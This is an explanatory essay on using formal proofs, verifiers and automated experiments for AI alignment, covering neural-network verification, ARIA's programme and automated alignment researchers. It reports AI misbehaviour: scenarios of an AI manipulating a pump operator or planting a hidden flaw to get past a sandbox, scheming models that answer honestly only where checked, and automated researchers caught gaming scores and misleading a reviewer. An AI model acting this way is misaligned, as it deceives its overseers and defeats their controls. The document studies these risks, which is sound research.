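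Developers have tried giving AI agents guardrails that use a world model to predict the results of each action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, the agents sometimes completed fewer tasks, and the amount of computation rose substantially. These guardrails are not formally verified, but a verified gatekeeper with an equally unreliable world model would have the same problem.

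### Effects that pass through people

If the AI system can also send messages to the operator on duty, who can switch the pumps off by hand, the world model has to describe the operator too.

A world model could allow the operator to respond to the AI system's messages in any way, including by switching off the pumps in every storm, but then it can't give a useful limit on the risk of overflow. It could instead exclude that behaviour because no operator has done it in twenty years, but nobody was trying to talk the operators into it then. An AI system trying to cause a flood could report that the pumps were about to catch fire, so that the operator would switch them off. The model might also try to predict the response to every possible message, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an AGI.

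Persuasion is harder to model than a clogged pump because the evidence is much weaker. The basin's figure of 0.4 can't be proved, but twelve hours of records support it well. The claim that no message would persuade an operator to switch off the pumps has neither proof nor good evidence. Engineers can run a pump until it breaks, but they can't try every manipulative message on people, and a more capable system may produce messages that no experiment tested.

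Developers of a public chatbot don't even know whom to model. Dickson points out that a user may post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. A true answer may also mislead, as a genuine photograph can when someone presents it out of context.

Engineers can still prove a narrower claim about the basin. They could require a second operator, who never receives the AI system's messages, to confirm any order to switch off the pumps. A prover could show that the control software always enforces this rule, whatever the AI system writes. The town would then need evidence that the second operator decides independently and doesn't just confirm whatever a worried colleague asks for.

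## Whether proofs can reach the neural network itself

A theorem that the control software requires two operators to confirm every shutdown is about the software, so it holds whatever the AI system writes. Alignment researchers also want to know whether the AI system itself would, for instance, try to talk an operator into a shutdown. The system's behaviour depends on a neural network, a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and large language models have billions of them.

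Unlike a flood basin, a trained network has an exact description in its parameters and arithmetic, so a theorem about its outputs can be proved without a world model. But that description is enormous, and people still have to find a property worth proving.

### Bounds for a single neuron

Suppose a neuron takes two sensor readings, a and b, and computes 2a − b. It outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative, a rule called ReLU. We want to know what the neuron can output when a is between 3 and 4 and b is between 1 and 3.

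A test would try some pairs of readings. Bound propagation works with the whole ranges:

1. 2a is between 6 and 8.
2. −b is between −3 and −1.
3. So 2a − b is between 3 and 7.
4. None of these values is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and the output is between 3 and 7.

This proves that the output is at most 7 for all of the infinitely many possible readings. The bounds are also exact, since the output is 7 when a = 4 and b = 1, and 3 when a = 3 and b = 3.

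### Why the bounds loosen

A second neuron computes 2a + b, which is between 7 and 11. The next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. If the verifier stores only the two ranges, it calculates that the result is between 7 − 7 = 0 and 11 − 3 = 8. The true result is 2b, which is between 2 and 6.

The range is twice as wide as it should be, because a result of 8 would require a to be 4 in one neuron and 3 in the other. If every layer doubled the error, ten layers would produce a range about a thousand times too wide.

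Better methods keep track of the inputs that neurons share. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope, the set of points that can be reached from a centre by limited, independent movements in fixed directions. Here, a is 3.5 + 0.5s and b is 2 + t, where s and t each range from −1 to 1. The neurons output 5 + s − t and 9 + s + t. Subtracting the first output from the second cancels s and leaves 4 + 2t, which gives the correct range of 2 to 6.

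ReLU makes the verifier's bounds less precise when a neuron's input could be either positive or negative. Suppose the input z is between −2 and 2. The true output is 0 when z is negative and equals z otherwise. A zonotope can't represent the bend at 0, so the verifier uses a band around a straight line, such as z/2 + 1/2, plus or minus 1/2. At z = 0, the band contains everything from 0 to 1, although the true output is 0. Each such neuron adds its own error, and all of these errors carry into later layers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that one method of this kind becomes impractical for BERT, a language model from 2018, because its descriptions grow with every layer.

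The verifier can remove the error by treating z below 0 and z above 0 as separate cases, since there is no bend within either. But 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion combinations of cases.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition called VNN-COMP compares verifiers on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools, the best of which combine bound propagation with splitting into cases. These are some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN:

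| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to turn follows set rules | 139 proved, 47 refuted, none left open |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Limited pixel changes don't alter the label | All 18 proved |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same, with each pixel value changing by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
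| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Limited pixel changes don't alter the label | 36 of 45 refuted, none proved |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't alter the label | 418 proved, 662 refuted, none left open |

The network's 138 million parameters are impressive, but each of those 18 theorems covers only slightly altered versions of one picture. The vision transformers are more relevant to alignment, because language models use the same architecture. They had two or three layers, and the winning tool still left 77 of 200 problems unsolved. The small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many as the larger of these transformers.

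Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer properties. That result deserves suspicion because the organisers had penalised ACT for ten answers on other problems, and the transformer set had been filtered to remove nearly all cases with a known counterexample. A tool that returned "proved" every time would therefore look perfect on this set. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

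The sentence classifiers are the closest in subject to alignment. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. However, a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the theorem covers only the small network that reads those numbers.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks perform worse. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one such network labelled 57% of the pictures correctly and was proven robust on 35%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% correctly.

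AI labour helps to build verifiers. Two researchers created a tool called Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It came second, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers for it, though they penalised eight of the other tools, including the winner, for at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. A verifier has to supply an input that anyone can run when it reports that a property fails, but it doesn't yet have to supply a proof when it reports that a property holds. The organisers call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal. Until then, anyone who uses an AI-written verifier has to trust its code, and so loses the main advantage of a formal proof.

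### What anyone can prove about a language model

For an image classifier, people can at least define a small neighbourhood around a picture. For a language model, the natural question is whether it behaves well on every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 pieces, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one. A practical proof needs a set of prompts structured enough to reason about as a whole, such as all prompts that follow a certain grammar, but it would not cover the other prompts a malicious user could send.

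Zhang and colleagues proved a much narrower result about two attention heads in GPT-2, parts of the network that determine which earlier words it uses. Earlier research had identified both heads as detecting repeated names. The team slightly varied the numbers that represent the words in 60 sentences. In all 60, they could prove that one head kept attending most to the same word. They could prove this for the other head in only one sentence, although both had seemed to do the same job on the original sentences.

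This is real information about the inside of a language model, but the variations were tiny. By the paper's own calibration, even changes two to four times as large move only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different word piece, so the theorem doesn't cover swapping a single word. The results for several layers also rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. Such an estimate is good evidence but not a proof, and a hostile prover could exploit the difference.

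### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A general-purpose verifier does not use any knowledge of how a particular network does its job. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such knowledge leads to better proofs. Its theorems gave a lower limit on how often single-layer transformers, trained to pick the largest of K numbers, answer correctly.

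Suppose a neural network takes four whole numbers as input, each from 0 to 63. A program can find the network's exact accuracy by running it on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. That counts as a proof, but nobody could run a language model on every possible input.

Suppose a researcher finds that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can check these two facts separately. It compares the attention that each number in a pair receives, which takes 4,096 comparisons, and then checks the copying for each of the 64 numbers. This is far less work, but the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so it may guarantee a much lower accuracy than the network really has.

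Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs. They also found that the tightness of the bound can show how faithful an explanation is. Other researchers have since taken up the method, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a general test of explanations. A program takes the network's parameters and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed level of performance. This suits untrusted AI labour well, because an AI system could propose the explanation, and a bad explanation would only produce a weak guarantee.

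The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every parameter, and the remainder looks like noise. Suppose the right answer leads the next best by 3 points, and 100 leftover terms can each move the lead by 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case, they all reduce the lead, which falls by 10 points, and the proof fails. The proof fails even if the terms nearly cancel out on every real input.

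### Heuristic arguments

It seems reasonable to treat the leftovers as noise if they behave like noise. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, studies such arguments, called heuristic arguments. Someone making a heuristic argument presumes that quantities are independent until given a reason to think otherwise.

If each of the 100 terms is equally likely to push up or down, their total is typically about 1 point, and it wipes out the 3-point lead only about once in a thousand cases. Now suppose someone shows that 50 of the terms always push together in the same direction, equally likely to be up or down. Those terms alone move the lead by 5 points, so the network gets the answer wrong about half the time. The new fact replaces the first estimate without exposing a mistake in the calculation.

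The center works on this because a large network may have no proof of good behaviour short enough to find, even if it behaves well for reasons people could describe. A heuristic argument might also estimate the chance of a disaster too rare to show up in tests. In 2024 two of the center's researchers, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, compared ways to estimate how often small language models produce a very rare output. Extrapolating from the network's internal numbers, which is closer to a heuristic argument, beat ordinary random sampling, but searching for inputs that cause the output did better still.

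Proofs are attractive for untrusted labour because a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers later, so it doesn't matter what the prover withheld. Heuristic arguments lack this property. An AI system that knows about the 50 linked terms could leave them out of a heuristic argument, and every step of its calculation would still be correct.

### Verifying what surrounds the network

People can also verify the software and hardware through which the network acts, as a gatekeeper does for the basin's pumps, without proving anything about the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to physical devices through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a formal condition before each action. Their example is a terrorist who uses AI to design and release a virus. The chips would not run an uncertified program, the DNA machine would reject the order and the drones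 would not fly, so the attack would have to get past several checks.

With this approach, we don't learn what the network would do without the checks. It also works only if the harmful action can be defined by a formula. Suppose an AI coding assistant runs in a sandbox with a proof that nothing inside can reach the internet. The assistant writes a useful program with a hidden flaw, and an engineer installs it on the company's public server as part of their job. The flaw then causes harm outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox worked exactly as proved.

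### Turning the network into ordinary code

The other way around the problem is to replace the trained network with verified code before deployment, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. They don't expect the code to be slower, because they think neural networks are powerful because they learn well, not because they run a finished algorithm efficiently.

They suggest two ways to obtain the code. A model could write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes down a law of motion. They worry that a system may need to be as capable as an AGI before it can do this for everything it has learned, which could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI system could study the network's parameters and extract the algorithm. One of their test problems is to train a network on sorted lists and have an AI system recover the sorting method.

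Sorting is an easy case because people can already specify the result, and they could have asked for a verified sorting program directly. Conversation and translation have no complete specification to check the extracted code against. If the network's skill consists of millions of overlapping rules, the code may also be as hard to understand as the network. Distillation loses any part of the skill that the code fails to capture, which for a language model could be most of what makes it useful.

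Current tools for reading networks are a long way from extracting whole algorithms. Researchers often train a simpler stand-in for part of a language model, so that they can label the stand-in's features with topics. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a request whose strongest features concerned culturing a pathogen. When a word was replaced with a synonym, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, and someone who relied on them would have approved the request.

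They then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the stand-ins can differ from GPT-2, working one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut this limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. Part of the cause may be GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym.

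These errors matter most when people use the stand-in to judge a network that is still deployed. If a company deploys the extracted code instead, the code can differ from the network and still be safe, as long as it meets its own specification.

### Whether small results carry over to large models

One sceptic with a background in software verification offered $1,000 for a proof of how much any of an image network's output probabilities could change when one pixel changed by the smallest possible step. This is much easier than proving any theorem about safety. Entrants could train or edit a standard network, as long as it still classified handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, but the proof could not involve running it.

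Someone proposed setting the first layer so that rounding would turn every pixel valued at 127 or below black and every brighter one white. The permitted step flips only the last binary digit of a pixel's value, which can't take it from 127 to 128, so the output would not change at all. The sceptic was happy to pay if this worked, but noted that it would show nothing about a network that does respond to small changes.

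More broadly, the sceptic thinks that proofs about simplified systems can't give reliable guarantees about large models, whose behaviour is more complex. Even the arithmetic may differ, since many proofs assume exact numbers and computers round them. Ladner and colleagues found no rule for borderline counterexamples that would work on every implementation. The competition results of 2026 don't refute the sceptic, because each theorem about the 138-million-parameter classifier concerns only one picture, and the prize was for a theorem about every possible picture.

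Defenders of formal methods reply that engineers can design networks that are easier to reason about, and that some theorems may hold for a whole class of networks, including large ones. Neither approach has yet produced a safety theorem about a large language model. Their stronger reply is that a gatekeeper can require a proof that each of the network's proposals is safe. This needs no theorem about the network itself, so the sceptic's argument about large models doesn't apply. It should be enough for a bounded task, where people can list the permitted actions and describe the harmful outcomes in advance.

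### How much of alignment remains

If the network stays unverified, how much the proofs cover depends on what the AI system does:

| Task | What proofs can cover | What still depends on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Writing formal proofs | Whether each proof is valid | Whether it tries hard and reports what it finds |
| Running pumps | The risk of a flood, within the world model | How well it does the job within the limits |
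| Writing software | Every property in the specification | Everything the specification leaves out |
| Advising people | Who receives the advice, and a reliable record of it | Whether the advice is honest and sound |

The agenda therefore covers much of the problem of limiting what an AI system can do, but very little of the problem of giving it the right goals or making it honest. Honesty has no agreed formal definition, and even if it had one, nobody could currently prove that a large language model meets it.

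Limits may be all the town needs for a pump controller, but they are much less adequate for an AI system that does alignment research. Researchers act on the training methods it recommends and its explanations of why experiments failed, and a verified sandbox can't stop them from believing a false explanation.

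## How much AI labour should go into proofs

Proofs can limit what an AI system does, but they can't show whether researchers should believe its explanations. There is therefore also reason to spend AI labour on other kinds of alignment research. The strength of that case depends partly on how much risk proofs can remove.

Take the flood basin again. The town can rely on its guarantee if the proof is valid, the specification is right and the world model is right. The guarantee can fail only if at least one of them is faulty, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

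```
P(guarantee fails) ≤ P(bad proof) + P(wrong specification) + P(wrong world model)
```

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 5%, 10% and 10%. The guarantee then has at most a 25% chance of failing, and less if faults can occur together. If the faults are independent, for example, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 23%.

Perfect proofs would lower the limit only to 20%, whereas halving each of the other two chances would lower it to 15%. A 5% chance of a bad proof is probably too high an estimate for a theorem that several independent checkers have accepted. If the chance is already 0.1%, the limit is 20.1%, and better proofs can't lower it below 20%.

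This sum applies to a guarantee the town already has. If nobody had proved anything about the pumps, the first proof would be worth much more than a tenth of a percentage point. So the sum counts only against spending more labour on proving a claim that already has a good proof while its specification and world model are still doubtful.

### People freed from proving

A supporter of proofs can reply that proofs that take little human work lower the other two chances as well, because people who used to write proofs can check specifications and models instead. If this extra checking halves both chances and the proofs are perfect, the limit falls from 25% to 10%. Five percentage points of that drop come from the proofs and ten from the extra checking.

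This is a good reply, and the Signal project supports it, since DeepMind's team was able to spend most of its effort on specifications. Specifications are also easier to correct when proofs take little labour. When a proof took person-years, engineers who had doubts about a specification had a strong reason to leave it alone.

But people who can write proofs may know nothing about pumps or rainfall, so they can't necessarily improve the world model. The reply also favours proofs that take little labour, but it doesn't justify spending a large share of AI labour on them. If AI systems can write the proofs with a small share of their labour, the rest can go into the specification and the model. That work includes looking for loopholes in the rules and comparing the model with the pump records, and most of it isn't proving.

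### Judging the work or judging the worker

Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research proposes a different use for the labour. His goal is AI systems that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), following the researcher Jan Leike. He expects it to be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence and to help greatly in building one. People could still supervise such systems and judge their work.

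Alignment research done by AIs is difficult to judge. Suppose you want to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate. You can read it and try to follow the claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. Or you can check the reputation of the professors who wrote it and how carefully other physicists reviewed it, which is process-focused evaluation.

People usually judge an argument both by its content and by what they know of the person making it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob doesn't seem able to invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A formal proof is unusual because whether a sound checker should accept it doesn't depend on Bob's intelligence.

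Researchers normally have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they need better ways to judge its output. AI systems can help with that, for example by splitting an evaluation into small tasks or by debating each other in front of a human judge. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such methods can go. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could assess new research in string theory, however the task was divided.

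### Three ways to evaluate research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some research, they only have to check whether a number improved, such as a model's score at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology and physics, they also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Scientists have a good record of agreeing on such questions, which he attributes to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

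Whether research counts as conceptual in his sense doesn't depend on how much imagination it takes. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions.

He thinks much of alignment research is like normal science, and in some ways easier. Experimenters can read and change everything inside a language model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, and the experiments run at computer speed. He is therefore fairly optimistic about automating this part. He worries more about the conceptual part, which includes working out how AI systems might become dangerous, choosing an overall strategy, and writing a safety case (an argument that a particular system is safe enough to use).

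Carlsmith says in a footnote that he doesn't count a theorem as conceptual research if people can check it formally. But much of the contribution of formal alignment work is supposed to be the formalisation itself, a precise definition that captures an intuitive idea. No formal method can establish that the definition captures the idea, and he counts formalisation as conceptual work. On his classification, then, AI systems that prove theorems do work that is easy to evaluate, while whoever writes the specifications does work that is hard to evaluate.

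### Using experiments to decide when to trust AI systems

Carlsmith wants to automate the experiments first and then run huge numbers of them to find out when people can trust AI systems with conceptual work. He suggests several kinds of experiment:

- Developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If they succeed, their method of supervising the model worked on a subject they couldn't judge directly.
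- Researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and find people who miss them. They then test whether AI assistance helps those people notice the mistakes.
- Developers train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, which people can still check. The result is evidence about how the model will behave at difficulty 3, where people can't check its answers.

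Some of this automation has already begun. Anthropic reports that its AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This problem is closely related to the physics example.

Putting proofs first is a way to avoid trusting the AI system. Carlsmith instead wants to find out how far people can trust it, because he expects some important questions never to become theorems or experiments. For example, a company deciding whether to rely on an AI system's opinion of a safety case would get little help from a thousand theorems by the same system about encryption software, but an experiment on whether its honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones might help. He includes formal methods among the ways to evaluate alignment research but considers them less central than experiments.

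Carlsmith's plan has a weakness that proof checking avoids. A scheming AI system, one that secretly works against its developers in pursuit of power, could answer honestly at difficulties 1 and 2 and dishonestly at difficulty 3, so the experiment would create false confidence. Carlsmith accepts this. He writes that if evidence about the process isn't reliable, people need very strong ways to check the output, and that he would then expect safer results from experimental and formal work than from conceptual work. He also thinks that getting research from scheming systems "should scare us", and that the first response should be to look for a different plan.

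Proofs deserve a larger share of AI research labour when a company has stronger reasons to suspect its AI systems. A suspect system might still withhold its best proofs, but at least the company wouldn't act on false ones.

### What automated experiments have achieved

AI labour could go into experiments instead of proofs, and the automated researchers that Chen and his colleagues built from Claude Opus 4.8 are a good test of that option. Five of them worked on each of ten failures, such as deception, and shared their results in a forum and on a leaderboard. At $4 an hour each, five researchers working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model usage.

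Chen and colleagues scored each training method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to score well by fixing only part of the problem. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

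A separate program scored the methods and rejected any that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Each failure also had one benchmark that the automated researchers never saw. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method improved the model's score on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly also showed up in Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations.

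Claude's lead over human researchers is smaller than one published comparison suggests. Anthropic reports that, on deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six people's ideas. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. However, for three of the seven failures for which people proposed methods, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities.

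Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the automated researchers chose their own direction, and found no clear difference. This is evidence against the premise that, in research other than proofs, the need for human judgement always grows in proportion to the AI labour. People had to choose and validate the benchmarks once, and a program could then score hundreds of attempts. A good benchmark is like a short specification with an enormous proof, because in both cases a fixed amount of human work makes a lot of AI labour useful.

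In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on ten failures combined, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for a model working on a stronger one, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the company's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%.

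### What the experiments took on trust

Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of them, an automated researcher resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. One of these researchers called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of these methods became a reported result.

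Claude Opus 4.8 monitored the automated researchers for cheating, and the researchers ran on the same model. If the model had a blind spot, both copies would probably share it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. But Anthropic warns that future models may not. A proof checker checks the proof itself, so it doesn't depend on what the prover reveals in its written reasoning.

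An experiment can mislead people in much the same ways as a proved guarantee:

| What can go wrong | In a proof | In an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The check itself | The checker accepts an invalid proof | The researcher games the score |
| The target | The specification leaves something out | The benchmark misses part of the failure |
| The link to reality | The world model is wrong | The model behaves differently once people use it |

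Proofs are clearly better at preventing the first problem. Neither method has a general advantage in setting the right target. When Chen and colleagues had the automated researchers optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so a narrow benchmark can mislead in the same way as a weak specification. Experiments have an advantage in linking results to reality for neural networks, because they measure the actual model, whose behaviour nobody can yet derive from a proof. But a benchmark isn't the real world, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

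Experiments also work less well for the failures people may fear most. Chen and colleagues point out that new or very rare failures have no benchmark, so automated researchers have nothing to optimise. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. If each trial took three days instead of half an hour, 150 trials run one after another would take well over a year.

### ARIA changes its plans

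ARIA, the British agency behind the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, has twice decided how to divide money between proofs and the work around them. Few organisations have had to make that decision, so ARIA's choices are useful evidence, even though they concern research grants more than AI labour.

ARIA (2025) originally planned to give £18 million to one organisation to run the programme's machine-learning research. Dalrymple cancelled the competition for this grant in 2025, after concluding that the necessary abilities would arrive anyway. He told ARIA that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team.

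The £18 million went to the programme's tooling instead. According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, this covers four areas:

- theory for describing many kinds of systems, including systems that contain neural networks
- databases and fast checkers that large numbers of AI agents can use at once
- ways for people to write and audit specifications with AI help
- social science on whose preferences a specification should reflect and how institutions can oversee the results

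Only part of this work is about proving. The theory helps people write better world models, and the last two areas aim mainly at better specifications. So after concluding that AI companies would supply the proving ability, ARIA put more money into the work that proofs depend on. This fits the sum of failure chances, where the total soon stops falling as proofs improve.

The second change concerned applications. The programme was originally meant to show that AI could safely run physical systems such as energy networks behind a gatekeeper, in the hope of building agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. ARIA also says on its programme page that rapid progress falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems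 behind it, so if anyone can download an equally dangerous system, the possible targets need protection as well.

ARIA therefore cancelled the planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple added that the programme needs to have an effect sooner if AI is going to change society sooner, and that software gives faster feedback than power grids. There was also a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter.

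The newest call, which ARIA opened on 4 September 2026, is for teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Teams must state which attacks the proofs cover and what assumptions the proofs rest on. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system. Even a programme built around proofs thus pays for experiments, because an attacker may succeed by doing something that the proof's assumptions rule out.

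None of this shows that proofs are the best use of AI labour for alignment. ARIA chose a field where specifications are relatively clear and defending against attacks is becoming more urgent. Secure software would help to contain an AI system or protect a water company from hackers, but it wouldn't make a model honest.

### Whether training on proofs makes AI more dangerous

A company that wants better provers may train its models on proofs, which may also make the models better at other tasks. That would be a drawback if general capability advances faster than people can make it safe.

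People who promote proofs openly acknowledge this effect. Dalrymple said that AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their next models on, and that they could use ARIA's open-source tools to improve formal reasoning. He called this a win for both sides, since better provers would make the tools more valuable. Carlsmith describes a more worrying version, in which developers might train AI systems in fields with clear scores until the systems become generally capable enough to work in fields without them. This could require much more powerful systems, which might be more likely to scheme.

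Neither of them measures how much proof training improves other abilities, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Carlsmith doubts that training on any sufficiently hard scored task eventually produces general intelligence. But some transfer to related skills seems likely. For example, a model that can prove a program secure has to understand how the program could fail, which is also what an attacker needs to know.

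If a company has an existing model prove that its log filter works, the model doesn't become more capable. The proofs can make models more capable only if the company or somebody else later trains on them. A company that worries about this can keep the proofs private, but then outsiders can't check them.

The extra downside also depends on what AI companies would do anyway. They already train models on mathematics and code for commercial reasons, so a small safety project that trains on proofs probably adds little to it. A project that created millions of new formal problems and gave them to every AI company might add much more.

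Experiments, like proofs, can also help make AI more capable. Carlsmith notes that better ways to supervise AI systems on hard tasks would help companies build more capable ones, and some people worry that research into how networks work internally would too. This is a reason to be careful about new training methods and data, but only a weak reason to prefer experiments to proofs.

### Which tasks suit which method

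Proofs suit a task when people can write down exactly what they want and have an exact description of the system. Ammann's list of possible applications includes cryptographic libraries, operating system kernels, compilers and processors. It also includes power electronics, medical devices and water treatment, which need a physical world model as well. For scientific fields such as climate modelling and epidemiology, she suggests that people may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. AI labour can still be useful there, but a consistent climate model may predict the wrong temperature.

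| Task | Main method | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Making sure that only approved users can copy a model's parameters | Proof | Whether the specification covers every way of copying them |
| Showing that a faster program gives the same results as the old one | Proof | Whether the old results were right |
| Running pumps or a power grid | Proof, with measurements to support the world model | Whether the measurements still apply, and how much risk to accept |
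| Making a model less likely to give in to mistaken users | Experiment | Whether the benchmarks resemble real conversations |
| Finding out how often a monitor misses sabotage | Experiment with planted sabotage | Whether real sabotage would look similar |
| Predicting new failures in the next model | Judgement, which later experiments can test | Which predictions to act on in the meantime |
| Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release | Judgement | How to combine all the evidence |

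To estimate roughly how much AI labour the proof tasks might need, suppose an AI company depends on a million lines of code to protect its models, restrict its agents and record their actions. At $5 a line, in line with the recent work on cryptographic code, proofs for all of it would cost $5 million. If most of this code is ten times harder to verify, they would cost $50 million. For a company that spends $200 million a year on AI labour for alignment, that is 2.5% to 25% of one year's budget.

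These numbers are only illustrative, but the proofs would have to cost at least $100 a line to take up half the budget. The company would probably run short of people to review the specifications before it ran short of AI labour to write the proofs. It would also need to update the proofs when the code changes, which should usually cost less than writing new ones.

Where there are several good benchmarks for the same failure, most of the remaining labour could go into experiments. Where there aren't, AI systems could help build more. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. They also suggest training a model to use earlier generations of AI systems to predict new failures. Researchers could easily score its predictions on past models, but they would have to wait until the next model exists to score predictions about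 it.

Judgement is hardest to supply in large amounts. Bowkis and colleagues warn that even AI systems that don't intend to mislead could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. More AI labour could make this worse if it only made assessments longer. AI systems would be more useful if they looked for specific errors in an assessment, such as two experiments that used the same faulty data, because people can confirm such errors without trusting the system that found them.
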